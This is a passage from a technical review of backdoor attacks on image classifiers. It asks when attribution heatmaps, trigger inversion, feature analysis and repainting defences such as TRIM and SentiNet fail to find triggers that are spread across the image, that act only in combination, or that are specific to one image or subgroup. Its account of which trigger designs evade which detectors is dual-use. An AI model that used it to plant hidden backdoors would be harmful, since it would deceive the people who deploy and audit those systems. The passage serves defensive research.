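The subtraction removes the trigger from the picture because the trigger raised every cell by the same amount. Without the subtraction, a cutoff at 15% of the maximum would be 0.375, and the mask of the triggered image would cover all four cells. Pasting that region onto a test image would replace the entire test image.

The object may also count against the target class. If its weight is $-0.5$, the weighted sum in its cell is $-0.5$, which the ReLU sets to 0. The map is then bright everywhere except on the object, which looks odd even after rescaling. The same kind of trigger can therefore produce a normal map or an odd one, depending on how the network relates the object to the target class.

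The coarse grid also hides fine detail. If each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, the map cannot show fine grain or a shift of a fraction of a pixel. A real network will respond somewhat unevenly to the trigger, but interpolation smooths this unevenness into broad blobs, which a viewer can easily mistake for a response to one part of the scene.

### Heatmap pictures as evidence

The arithmetic shows that a distributed trigger can go undetected in a heatmap. It is harder to establish how often this happens, because papers on new triggers often support their claims of evasion with a few pairs of similar-looking maps and don't report a detection rate.

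*AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors in networks that restore blurred or damaged photographs of faces. When the trigger is present, a backdoored network returns a blurry face. The paper compares Grad-CAM maps of clean and triggered images for four triggers. The maps were similar but visibly different for WaNet and for a hidden pattern that varies with the image. They were nearly the same for two frequency triggers, the paper's own and an earlier one called FIBA. Song and colleagues conclude that frequency triggers change the image so little that the network's internal features, and therefore the maps, hardly change.

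Their other measurements do not fit this explanation well. The signal-to-noise ratio of the images against high-quality originals was 22.21 without a trigger, 22.19 with the varying pattern and 21.09 with FIBA. The varying pattern damaged the image less than FIBA did, yet its maps were easier to tell apart. FIBA's change at low frequencies was almost nine times that of the newer frequency trigger, yet both left the maps looking normal. Something other than the size of the change must matter. The evidence is also limited to one figure for one network, on a task without object classes, so it is hard to apply to image classifiers.

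STRIP, which had caught the optimised patches on CLIP, failed to detect the triggers in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024). These triggers change each pixel value by at most 1% or 2% of its range, and STRIP failed because blending other pictures into the image weakened such faint triggers. One trigger made real objects disappear from the object detector's output, one changed their labels, and one made the detector report objects that weren't there. The attacks succeeded between 87% and nearly 100% of the time on three object detectors.

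But the Grad-CAM maps looked abnormal for all three attacks. When objects disappeared, the map for the background class was active across the entire image. When labels changed, the map for the target class was unusually strong on every object. This evidence is somewhat stronger because Shin designed the attacks and had no incentive to show that a common method might expose them.

An abnormal map may not show where the trigger is. For the attack that created false objects, Shin placed the trigger in the bottom right corner, in an area a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image. The map was more active outside the false object's box than inside it. A person might notice that something was wrong, but a defence that deleted the brightest region would have left the trigger in place.

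Shin also gives a single figure and no detection rate. A few examples are weak evidence of how often a method works, especially since authors rarely choose them at random. If heatmaps exposed a trigger in a share $p$ of images, three randomly chosen examples would all look normal with probability $(1-p)^3$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 12.5%, so three normal-looking heatmaps would not be surprising.

A useful test would fix a rule for calling a map abnormal, apply it to many clean and triggered images, and report how often the rule was right on each. Neither study does this. In both, the researcher knew which images contained the trigger, and Shin also chose which class to map for each attack. A defender would have to judge a map without a clean version of the same image for comparison.

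### Looking for the trigger in frequencies and features

Defenders can describe the image as a sum of waves instead of searching for a region, which makes a trigger that changes one wave compact again. Changing that wave's strength alters every pixel but only one number in the list of wave strengths.

White noise, the kind used in the NoiseAttack experiments, has the same power at every frequency, equal to its variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary photographs have most of their power at low frequencies and very little at high ones. Suppose a photograph has a power of 10,000 at a low frequency and 10 at a high one, and the noise adds 25 to each. The power rises by only 0.25% at the low frequency but by 250% at the high one. A defender could therefore detect the noise by checking the high frequencies, although the natural grain in a photograph taken in dim light might cause a false alarm.

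A trigger confined to low frequencies avoids this check. When Song and colleagues compared clean and triggered images, the mean squared difference for FIBA was 312.20 at low frequencies and 0.55 at high ones. For their own trigger, the values were 35.50 and 0.59. Most of the change is therefore at low frequencies, where natural images vary most. Song and colleagues could measure the change because they had both versions of each image, but a defender has only one version and must compare it with photographs in general.

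A defender can also examine the network's internal features. A trigger that barely changes the pixels must still change the output, so it must change the features in some late layer. If triggered images form a separate group there, the defender can find that group without knowing which pixels caused it.

Tajalli and colleagues measured this separation in several ways. One is the silhouette score. If a point's average distance to its own group is $a$ and its average distance to the other group is $b$, its score is

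$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A point at distance 1 from its own group and 2 from the other scores 0.5. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the average score was 0.51 for the visible patch, 0.50 for the trigger that reduces colour levels, 0.47 for the blended picture and 0.38 for WaNet. The colour-level and blended triggers were therefore almost as easy to separate in the features as the visible patch, despite being hidden from the eye.

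WaNet's lower score partly reflects how the measure works. Its triggered images split into subgroups by their original class, which increases the distances within the group even if each subgroup is well away from the clean images. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also compare each subgroup $P_p$ with the clean images $B_t$ of the target class:

$$\text{DBI}_{t,p} = \frac{S(B_t)+S(P_p)}{M(B_t,P_p)}$$

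Here $S$ is the average distance of a group's points from its centre, and $M$ is the distance between the two centres. If the average distances are 2 and 1 and the centres are 6 apart, the score is 0.5. If the centres are only 1.5 apart, the groups overlap and the score rises to 2. Averaged over the original classes, WaNet scored 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the patch and 0.74 for the blended picture. WaNet is therefore easier to separate than the blended picture on this measure, but harder on the silhouette score.

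### Stealth in the image, the features and the weights

These feature measurements come from a larger comparison in which Tajalli and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that is hard to see in the image is also hard to detect in the network's features and weights. They applied ten attacks to four image datasets at various poisoning rates, producing 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, and ran some further tests on two other architectures. For each model they measured changes to the image, separation in the features, and signs in the weights that a few channels (the filters of a layer) carry the backdoor.

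The table gives each attack's average rank on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the smallest trace among the models for the same image collection.

| Trigger | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNets) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Style filter (DFST) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
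| Optimised faint pattern (Grond) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

WaNet leaves a small trace in the image, but its trace in the weights ranks level with that of the visible patch. Of the ten attacks, BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image but one of the larger traces in the weights. No attack leaves the smallest trace in all three places.

Two measures of the image ranked the attacks fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.66. Measures of the image had a correlation of $-0.11$ with measures of the features and $-0.24$ with measures of the weights. Because several models share each attack, Tajalli and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole attacks, and the intervals for both negative correlations include zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that a faint trigger may leave a large trace in the model, but weaker evidence that making a trigger fainter tends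 to increase the trace.

Part of the apparent trade-off may come from one of the measures. To find channels that the backdoor uses, Tajalli and colleagues divide a channel's response to the trigger in the backdoored model by its response in a clean model, then multiply by the channel's possible influence on later layers. A clean model hardly responds to a very faint trigger, so the small denominator alone can make the ratio large. The strongest relation they found between the image and the model is between the total change to the pixels and this measure, with an interval for the correlation from $-0.80$ to $-0.47$.

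A small trace can also mean that the attack failed. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, BppAttack left almost no separation in the features on one dataset, but it also succeeded on only 1% of triggered images. When Tajalli and colleagues excluded models with an attack success rate below 60%, the attack with the smallest trace in each place did not change. WaNet's success rate ranged from 64% to 99.8% across random seeds in otherwise identical training, and it was only 22% on a vision transformer. A heatmap comparison that uses a single WaNet model may therefore be testing a much weaker backdoor than readers would expect.

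Grond is the hardest case for defenders. Its trigger is a faint pattern over nearly the whole image. The attacker controls training and avoids concentrating the backdoor in a few channels. Grond's worst average rank is 0.42, so it doesn't leave a large trace anywhere. In exchange, the attack is less reliable. At the higher of two poisoning rates, it succeeded on 93% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 but on 59% to 76% on the other three datasets.

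The measurements are not a detector, as Tajalli and colleagues state. All but one require the trigger or the poisoned training images, which a buyer does not have. The exception is a bound on how strongly each channel can amplify its input, which anyone with the weights can compute. On CIFAR-10, its highest value was 6.09 in the clean model, 6.33 with WaNet and 6.49 with the blended picture. Retraining a backdoored model with another seed typically changes this value by about 17%, so neither increase is strong evidence of a backdoor. BppAttack's value of 9.42 stood out more clearly.

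The study also compares the measurements with the results of ten existing defences. Defences based on features did best against attacks that left a large trace in the features, and the same pattern held for defences based on the image or the weights. None of the ten uses attribution maps, and the study doesn't measure any, so it cannot show how many of these triggers a heatmap would miss. It does show that a defender who finds a normal-looking map can still check for traces elsewhere.

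### Repainting regions without access to the model

Checking features and weights requires access to the model, but a customer who uses a classifier over the internet can only send images and read the answers. For this case, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy propose TRIM, which uses neither heatmaps nor clean reference images. They say it makes no assumptions about the trigger's type, shape or location.

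TRIM first divides the image into segments with a general-purpose segmentation model. It discards any segment that covers more than 25% of the image, because such a segment is probably the main object or the background. It then repaints the remaining segments one at a time, using the surrounding pixels for small images and a generative model for large ones, and sends each version to the classifier. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image and $\tilde{x}_i$ the version with segment $i$ repainted, TRIM flags the segment when

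$$f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x)$$

Finally it repaints all the flagged segments together in the original image and accepts the classifier's new answer.

To save time, TRIM keeps a record of the segments it has already tested. A separate network turns each segment into a list of features $z$, and TRIM reuses an earlier verdict when the similarity

$$\kappa(z_i,z_j) = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|z_i-z_j\|_2^2\big)$$

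exceeds 0.9, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. After 1,000 images, only 10% of the segments on CIFAR-10 and 28% on a ten-class part of ImageNet still needed repainting.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On the ImageNet classes, the average attack success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. The initial success rate was lower on the ImageNet classes because one of the five attacks worked on only 10.46% of images even without a defence.

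TRIM reduced the success rate of a blended trigger from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10, but the table's caption describes the triggers as 3 by 3 pixels. A blended trigger of that size is a faint patch and isn't spread across the image. TRIM also reduced the success rate of an attack labelled "distributed" from 88.21% to 2.03%. That trigger consists of several separate pieces, so TRIM, like Februus, may need to remove only some of them to stop the attack. The results include no tests on warping, noise or frequency triggers.

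TRIM's design suggests it could miss a trigger spread over the whole image. Suppose an evenly spread trigger adds 10 points to the target class's score, putting it 6 points ahead of the true class. The largest segment TRIM considers covers a quarter of the image, so repainting it removes only 2.5 points. The prediction doesn't change, and TRIM doesn't flag the segment. Repainting several segments together would remove enough of the trigger to change the prediction, but TRIM combines only segments that changed it on their own. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation for several weak triggers in one image, and it also applies to a single trigger that is weak everywhere.

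Repainting more of the image can make the defense worse. In a test with a visible patch, increasing the share of candidate segments that TRIM selects from 15% to 50% reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%.

Another option is to process the whole image, which avoids having to find the trigger. In the same comparison, ZIP, an earlier method of this kind, reduced the blended trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.62%, lower than TRIM's 6.13%, and its clean accuracy was 82.54%. But on the larger ImageNet images, the same attack still succeeded 88.12% of the time after ZIP processed them.

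## Triggers whose parts act only in combination

An evenly spread trigger is hard to see on an attribution map, but the effects of its parts add up, so the sum of the map's values can reveal it. The effects don't add up for a nonlinear trigger, such as two stickers that change the prediction only when both are present. An attribution map has one number per pixel, and *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) points out that these numbers don't indicate relationships between pixels. Every attribution method therefore has to divide a joint effect among individual pixels, and the result can mislead a defender.

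### Four small functions

The trigger parts $a$ and $b$ each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each function outputs the target class's score. One function instead combines a trigger $t$ with ordinary image content $c$. The reference input is all zeros, and occlusion sets one feature to 0. Each cell gives the first feature's attribution score, then the second's.

| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
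|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts: $\min(1, a+b)$ at (1,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both parts necessary: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ at (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Trigger times content: $t\cdot c$ at (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Exactly one part: $a+b-2ab$ at (1,0) | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When the parts are redundant, either one alone produces the full score. With both present, the score has levelled off, so the gradient is zero and covering one part does not change the score. A defender who covers one region at a time would conclude that neither part matters, although together they produce the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this error. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the function is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, which rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is then flat, so each part receives an attribution of 0.5.

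Real networks may seldom level off this completely, since SentiNet's heatmaps usually covered both patches in pictures with two. Redundancy causes more trouble when a defender tries to remove the trigger, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests of Februus on images with several complete triggers.

If both parts are necessary, every method in the table marks both of them on a triggered input. Covering either part removes the whole effect, so occlusion scores each part 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. A defence that deletes regions therefore needs to delete only one part. But the transplant test fails if the mask contains only one part, because that part does nothing by itself. On a clean input, (0,0), both gradients are zero, so a method that computes gradients on clean images, as NeuronInspect does, would find no trace of the trigger.

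The product $t\cdot c$ describes a trigger that works only if the image also contains certain content, such as a face. Integrated gradients assigns half of the score to the face. Two necessary stickers would get the same scores, so a defender can't tell from the map whether the second feature belongs to the attack. A transplant test also needs clean images that contain the right content. However, the gradient could reveal this trigger before it appears, because on a clean image with a face, $(t,c)=(0,1)$, the gradient for $t$ is 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both score $t$ as 0 on that image because the trigger is absent.

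The last function is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one part is present. At (1,0), three of the four methods assign all the attribution to $a$, even though adding $b$ would switch the output off. Only the plain gradient reflects this, giving $b$ a value of −1. The maps show the active part, so a defender would find the sticker but not the condition that disables it. Someone who pasted the sticker onto pictures containing $b$ would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

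Statistics on single features don't help with XOR either. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) explains that if each part is present half of the time, independently of the other, knowing whether one part is present doesn't help predict the output. In the same paper, an importance score from XGBoost, which combines decision trees, gave all the weight to one feature and none to the other.

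### Shapley values and interaction scores

Shapley values come from game theory. They add the features to the reference input one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. With two features, the value of $a$ at (1,1) is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]$$

When the parts are redundant, the first part added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each part averages 0.5. When both parts are necessary, only the second part added raises the score by 1, so the average is again 0.5. For all four functions in the table, Shapley values equal integrated gradients.

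An interaction score measures the joint effect directly. The simplest version takes the output with both parts, subtracts the output with each part alone and adds back the output with neither:

$$I_{ab} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives an example in which two established measures, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index, take this form. The table below compares this form with single-feature scores when both parts are present, and also includes an ordinary sum.

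| How the parts combine | Integrated gradients or Shapley | Interaction score | Output after removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum, $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | falls from 1 to 0.5 |
| Redundant parts | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | stays at 1 |
| Both parts necessary | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Exactly one part | 0, 0 | −2 | rises from 0 to 1 |

The single-feature scores are identical in the first three rows, although removing a part has a different effect in each. The interaction score differs between these rows, but it can't distinguish two necessary stickers from a trigger that needs ordinary content, since both score 1. To detect XOR, the defender also has to know which second part to add, because at (1,0) $b$ already equals its reference value and the interaction score is 0.

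An interaction score also differs from the pair's total contribution. For example, two redundant parts together raise the output by 1 but have an interaction score of −1. *How does this interaction affect me?* criticises the two Shapley indices because their scores don't match a feature set's joint contribution.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on single-feature scores. It applies to methods that are complete, so that the scores add up to the change in output, and linear, so that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, have both properties. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though the proof doesn't establish how often they fail on ordinary networks. Bilodeau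 and colleagues add that once the user has defined the question, running the model repeatedly can work better. A defender who suspects two stickers can cover each one, then both, and compare the outputs.

Gradients can also measure interactions. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own scores, to find out how much feature $j$ changes the attribution of feature $i$. For two different features, this gives

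$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-\bar{x}_i)(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(\bar{x}+\alpha\beta(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

For the XOR function at (1,1), the second derivative is −2 and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so the interaction is −0.5. At (0,0) it is 0. Janizek and colleagues found the same contrast in a neural network that represents XOR. Integrated gradients assigned identical scores to the two inputs, while their method, Integrated Hessians, showed a negative interaction only when both features were on. Networks built from ReLUs consist of linear pieces with second derivatives of zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which doesn't require retraining.

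### The cost of checking combinations

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features. A small colour image with 3,072 values has $2^{3072}$ combinations, so people estimate Shapley values from a sample of them.

There are far fewer pairs, but still a lot of them:

$$\frac{3072\times 3071}{2} \approx 4.7\text{ million}$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has about 11.3 billion pairs of input values. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take about an hour per input with 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than other methods for small inputs but became more practical as the number of features grew, because a graphics card can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

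A defender could reduce the number of pairs to test by grouping pixels. Dividing a 32 by 32 image into 64 patches leaves only 2,016 pairs, but this misses any interaction inside a patch. Testing pairs can also miss a trigger with three necessary parts, because every interaction score is zero if the third part is absent. Without grouping, the image's 3,072 values form about 4.8 billion triples.

### Attribution on networks trained on logic

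In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas until the networks were 100% accurate. Each network had 12 inputs, and the formula could leave some of them unused. The table shows how often the highest-scoring inputs exactly matched the ones that decided the output.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | Two XORs joined by AND |
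|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 88.0% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Input gradient | 84.2% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 95.8% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 64.2% | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| B-ReX | 99.2% | 98.6% | 100% | 63.8% |

Shapley values lost the most accuracy on XOR. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues explain that a true input can raise or lower the output of XOR depending on its partner, so the estimate depends heavily on which combinations the method samples. A logical formula is defined only for true and false, so the gradient between those values depends on what the network happened to learn. Gradient times input probably does so badly on AND because the decisive input is often false, which is encoded as 0 and therefore always scores 0.

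B-ReX, the researchers' own method, estimates an input's responsibility for the output, defined as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that have to change before this one becomes decisive. When two redundant parts are present, one has to disappear before the other matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In XOR at (1,0), flipping either part changes the output, so the absent part and the present part both have a responsibility of 1. B-ReX makes its estimates by altering blocks of inputs and then dividing the influential blocks further, but it matched the decisive inputs only 63.8% of the time on the most complex formula. A defender would also find it harder to apply to images, where an absent sticker could have any shape and colour.

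Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested 14 methods on convolutional networks and transformers trained on combinations of AND, OR and XOR. They added inputs that had no effect on the answer and counted how often a necessary input scored below one of these. Integrated gradients did best, making this error on 26.4% of examples, averaged over the two classes. Grad-CAM made it on 46.5%. All methods had difficulty when the formula included XOR. Grad-CAM also had particular trouble with redundant inputs, as expected from the zero gradient in the first toy function.

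Schwenke and Atzmueller then tried to reproduce the networks' predictions using the attribution scores as weights. For all 14 methods, weights on pairs of inputs did better than weights on single inputs. With integrated gradients, for example, agreement with the network rose from 50.1% to 63.4%. They argue that attribution often works on photographs because recognising an object mostly involves AND and OR, and rarely XOR. This may be true of ordinary classes, but an attacker can choose how the parts of a trigger combine.

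Nonlinearity doesn't always make a pattern hard to locate. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested attribution methods on images whose classes depended on small block shapes. Methods that did well when the shapes' effects added up mostly did worse on nonlinear versions, but some of them did best on an XOR task in which both shapes were always present in fixed positions. Varying the shapes' positions caused more difficulty.

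### Backdoors that respond only close to their trigger

Trigger inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse search by following gradients, so they can find the trigger only if patterns that roughly resemble it also raise the target class's score.

Suppose a trigger consists of nine values between 0 and 1, and the backdoor responds only when each value is within a distance $r$ of the correct one. Ignoring the ends of the range, a random starting pattern falls inside this neighbourhood with probability

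$$(2r)^9$$

At $r = 0.4$, this is about 13%, and at $r = 0.1$ it is about one in two million. If the response is flat everywhere else, the gradient there is zero and cannot guide the search. A search that gets close can still jump over the neighbourhood if its steps are too large. A real network's response is never perfectly flat, but following its slope may lead to an unrelated pattern.

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this neighbourhood for ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10 by searching for the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stopped it from working. Backdoors that tolerated larger changes were easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, and tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in detection ($r^2 = 0.60$). Ordinary poisoning often produced a wide neighbourhood, with the backdoor tolerating more noise than the network's normal task.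 This would explain why gradient search had worked so well.

The ten attacks differ in many ways besides tolerance, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of cause. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared backdoors with the same kind of trigger before and after narrowing the response. For a visible patch, the chance that Neural Cleanse ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 79.9% to 54.7%, where guessing gives 50%. For two similar methods, it fell from 84.0% to 56.1% (TABOR) and from 85.3% to 60.1% (K-arm). Much smaller search steps didn't help Neural Cleanse. The recovered patterns overlapped little with the real triggers, and many also worked on clean networks, so the searches had probably found natural features.

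A fourth inversion method, Pixel, still reached 80.2%, down from 91.8%, so a narrow response doesn't defeat every gradient search. The precision of these figures is also doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues describe two clean and two backdoored models per dataset and architecture, and a ranking score for so few models could not come out at 79.9%. They don't make clear how they calculated such figures.

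The experiments didn't include attribution maps. A narrow response should not show up on a map of a clean image, for the same reason that the search fails. But a gradient map of a triggered image might mark the trigger strongly, because the score changes steeply around it.

### The nearest test on image backdoors

The case against attribution maps for backdoors with AND or XOR triggers comes from theory and from small logic networks that had no backdoor. The closest measurement on backdoored image classifiers concerns triggers that depend on the rest of the image. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, examined four attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a success rate above 99%. They computed a map with guided backpropagation, rescaled it to look like an input image and fed it back into the network. If the map contained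 everything the network needed, the evidence for its decision should have stayed about the same.

They measured this by adding up the changes in each last-layer feature's contribution to the decision, dividing that sum by the original total contribution, and subtracting the result from 1. If the contributions originally totalled 10 and the changes add up to 3, the score is 0.7. If the changes add up to 15, the score is −0.5.

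Two patch-trigger attacks, one of which varied the patch's position, mostly had high scores, meaning that the information in the map was enough for the decision. WaNet and an attack that makes a separate trigger for each image mostly had low scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the triggers in the latter two attacks need context, as in the function $t\cdot c$. WaNet's warp, for instance, has no effect without image content to distort.

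According to Zheng and colleagues, the maps still highlighted the trigger in all four attacks, so dependence on context did not hide it. However, they give no overlap score for this, and they knew where to look. The low scores may also have another cause, since a rescaled map is an unusual input and may lose details that a faint warp depends on. Still, the result shows a gap in benchmarks built on patch triggers, such as Lin and colleagues', which test attribution only on triggers that can decide the output by themselves.

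## Triggers that change with the input

The transplant test relies on a trigger working on whatever image the defender pastes it onto. Some triggers work only on the image the attacker made them for, or only on certain kinds of image. Even a perfectly outlined trigger of this sort looks harmless when the defender pastes it onto the wrong image.

Let $f$ be the network, $g(x)$ the trigger for image $x$, and $x\oplus g(x)$ the triggered image. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $y_2$ is the true class of $x_2$, a trigger can have either or both of these properties:

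$$\text{variation: } g(x_1)\neq g(x_2), \qquad \text{exclusiveness: } f(x_2\oplus g(x_1)) = y_2$$

The transplant test can catch triggers that vary between images, because the defender cuts the salient region out of the suspicious image itself and checks whether it also works on other images. The test fails if each trigger works only on the image it was made for.

The same distinction affects whether trigger inversion detects a backdoor. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) compared two backdoors on CIFAR-10. In the first, the trigger varied from image to image, but each trigger also worked on nearly every other image. Neural Cleanse detected this backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43, above its threshold of 2. In the second, the triggers also varied, but each was made to work only on its own image, and the index stayed below the threshold.

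### A different visible pattern on each image

Nguyen and Tran's exclusive triggers are visible coloured patterns that differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded on 99.32% of triggered images. When images carried triggers made for other images, the network classified 88.16% of them correctly, compared with 94.65% without any trigger. For traffic signs, accuracy with mismatched triggers was 96.80%.

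These numbers roughly limit how well the transplant test could work, even with a perfect mask. Pasting a CIFAR-10 trigger onto 100 clean images would change at most about 12 predictions to the target class, whereas a fixed trigger would change nearly all of them.

The heatmap may fail too. Nguyen and Tran show Grad-CAM maps in which the bright area spreads over the picture instead of concentrating on the trigger. They attribute this to the network having to match the trigger to the image content, which makes the two equally important. This is the trigger-times-content case, in which integrated gradients gave half the score to each. The trigger should therefore keep part of the attribution, and a careful defender might still find it within the larger highlighted area. Nguyen and Tran show only example maps and report no overlap score, so it is unclear how often the map misses the trigger entirely.

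In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) re-implemented SentiNet and tested it on 4,000 images from each of two collections, half of them triggered. The table shows the share of triggered images that each detector caught. SCAn is an earlier detector that uses a network's internal features, and Beatrix is Ma and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | Fixed trigger, traffic signs | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware trigger, traffic signs | Input-aware trigger, CIFAR-10 |
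|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 91.5% | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| STRIP | 86.7% | 87.8% | 23.0% | 20.9% |
| SCAn | 88.0% | 91.0% | 83.3% | 28.6% |
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

SentiNet's score of exactly zero is surprising. Its other figures in the fixed-trigger test imply that it falsely flagged about 3% to 4% of clean images. A detector that couldn't distinguish triggered images from clean ones would flag a similar share of the triggered images, or about 60 of 2,000. To flag none, SentiNet must have rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones.

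A plausible reason is that the salient region in a correctly labeled photograph of a plane contains real evidence for "plane", which may change a few predictions when the defender pastes it onto other images. If a trigger makes the network label a dog as a plane, the region contains parts of a dog and a trigger that doesn't work on other images. Ma and colleagues don't examine this explanation, and the exact figure may depend on how they implemented SentiNet, but the results with mismatched triggers give reason to expect a near-total failure.

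Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger being exclusive and lying in separate parts of the image. Exclusiveness is probably the main cause, because Chou and colleagues' version of SentiNet had handled two separate patches in one image. However, a detection rate can't show which step failed, and Ma and colleagues didn't measure how well the masks covered the triggers.

### Invisible changes that differ from image to image

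*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes ISSBA, an attack that adds faint noise to the whole image, with a different pattern in each image. It succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images from 200 ImageNet classes and on all triggered images in a face recognition task.

"Invisible" is a relative term. Li and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels for the ImageNet images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, this corresponds to a typical change of

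$$\frac{255}{10^{27.2/20}} \approx 11$$

or about 4% of the range. They judge that the images still look natural.

This trigger mainly defeats the location step. Li and colleagues point out that a saliency map reveals a trigger only if the trigger is compact and large enough. In their example pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted a 20-by-20-pixel square, whether it was solid or blended faintly into the image, but didn't reveal the noise. They present this as resistance to SentiNet, although they didn't run SentiNet or report a detection rate.

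Even when a backdoor uses a different trigger for each image, a trigger made for one image can work on others, depending on the dataset. On ImageNet, noise made for one image worked on another only 23.3% of the time, but on faces it worked 98.1% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for a trigger to carry over.

A defender can't easily use a transplant test to exploit this because, as with other distributed triggers, there is no region to cut out. Li and colleagues could isolate the noise and add it to another face by subtracting the clean original, which a defender doesn't have.

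Grad-CAM's failure doesn't mean that every attribution method misses such triggers, since finer-grained maps helped against a similar attack in the BackX benchmark.

### Triggers that work on one subgroup

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) attacks images of one class, such as birds, and divides them into subgroups. Each subgroup has its own trigger, which can be a plain coloured patch in the corner of the picture. A patch should work only on its own subgroup, and it should stop working if another subgroup's patch is also present. The subgroups may be species of bird, or they may follow features that a person can't interpret.

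The correct patch succeeded on 89.0% to 96.5% of images across four datasets. Wrong patches and combinations of patches succeeded on less than 7% of images on average. On images from other classes, a patch succeeded 11% to 20% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for three backdoors and a clean model. Grad-CAM highlighted the trigger when it was a fixed patch. It also highlighted the triggers from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), which differ in pattern and position even for the same target class. The maps for LOTUS looked much like the clean model's, although the patches were plainly visible in the images.

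Varying the trigger is therefore not enough to hide it from a heatmap. Nguyen and Tran found the same in their own pictures. Grad-CAM easily located the triggers from the earlier dynamic attack, but its maps spread out for triggers matched to the image. In both comparisons, the triggers that escaped were those whose effect depended on the rest of the picture.

It is less clear why a visible patch would disappear from the map completely. If the patch and the subgroup's features simply multiplied, the patch should still receive some credit. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably isn't the whole explanation, because the fixed patches showed up. Cheng and colleagues give only pictures, without an overlap score or a detection rate, so LOTUS may not always produce a normal map.

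The transplant test would have trouble even with a good saliency map. If a defender pastes a LOTUS patch onto CIFAR-10 images from the nine non-target classes, and the attack uses four equal subgroups, the patch matches about 3% of the images and succeeds on 94% of those. It succeeds on about 14% of the rest, for an overall success rate of roughly 17%. That is higher than the rate for an ordinary image region, but far lower than the rate for a universal trigger.

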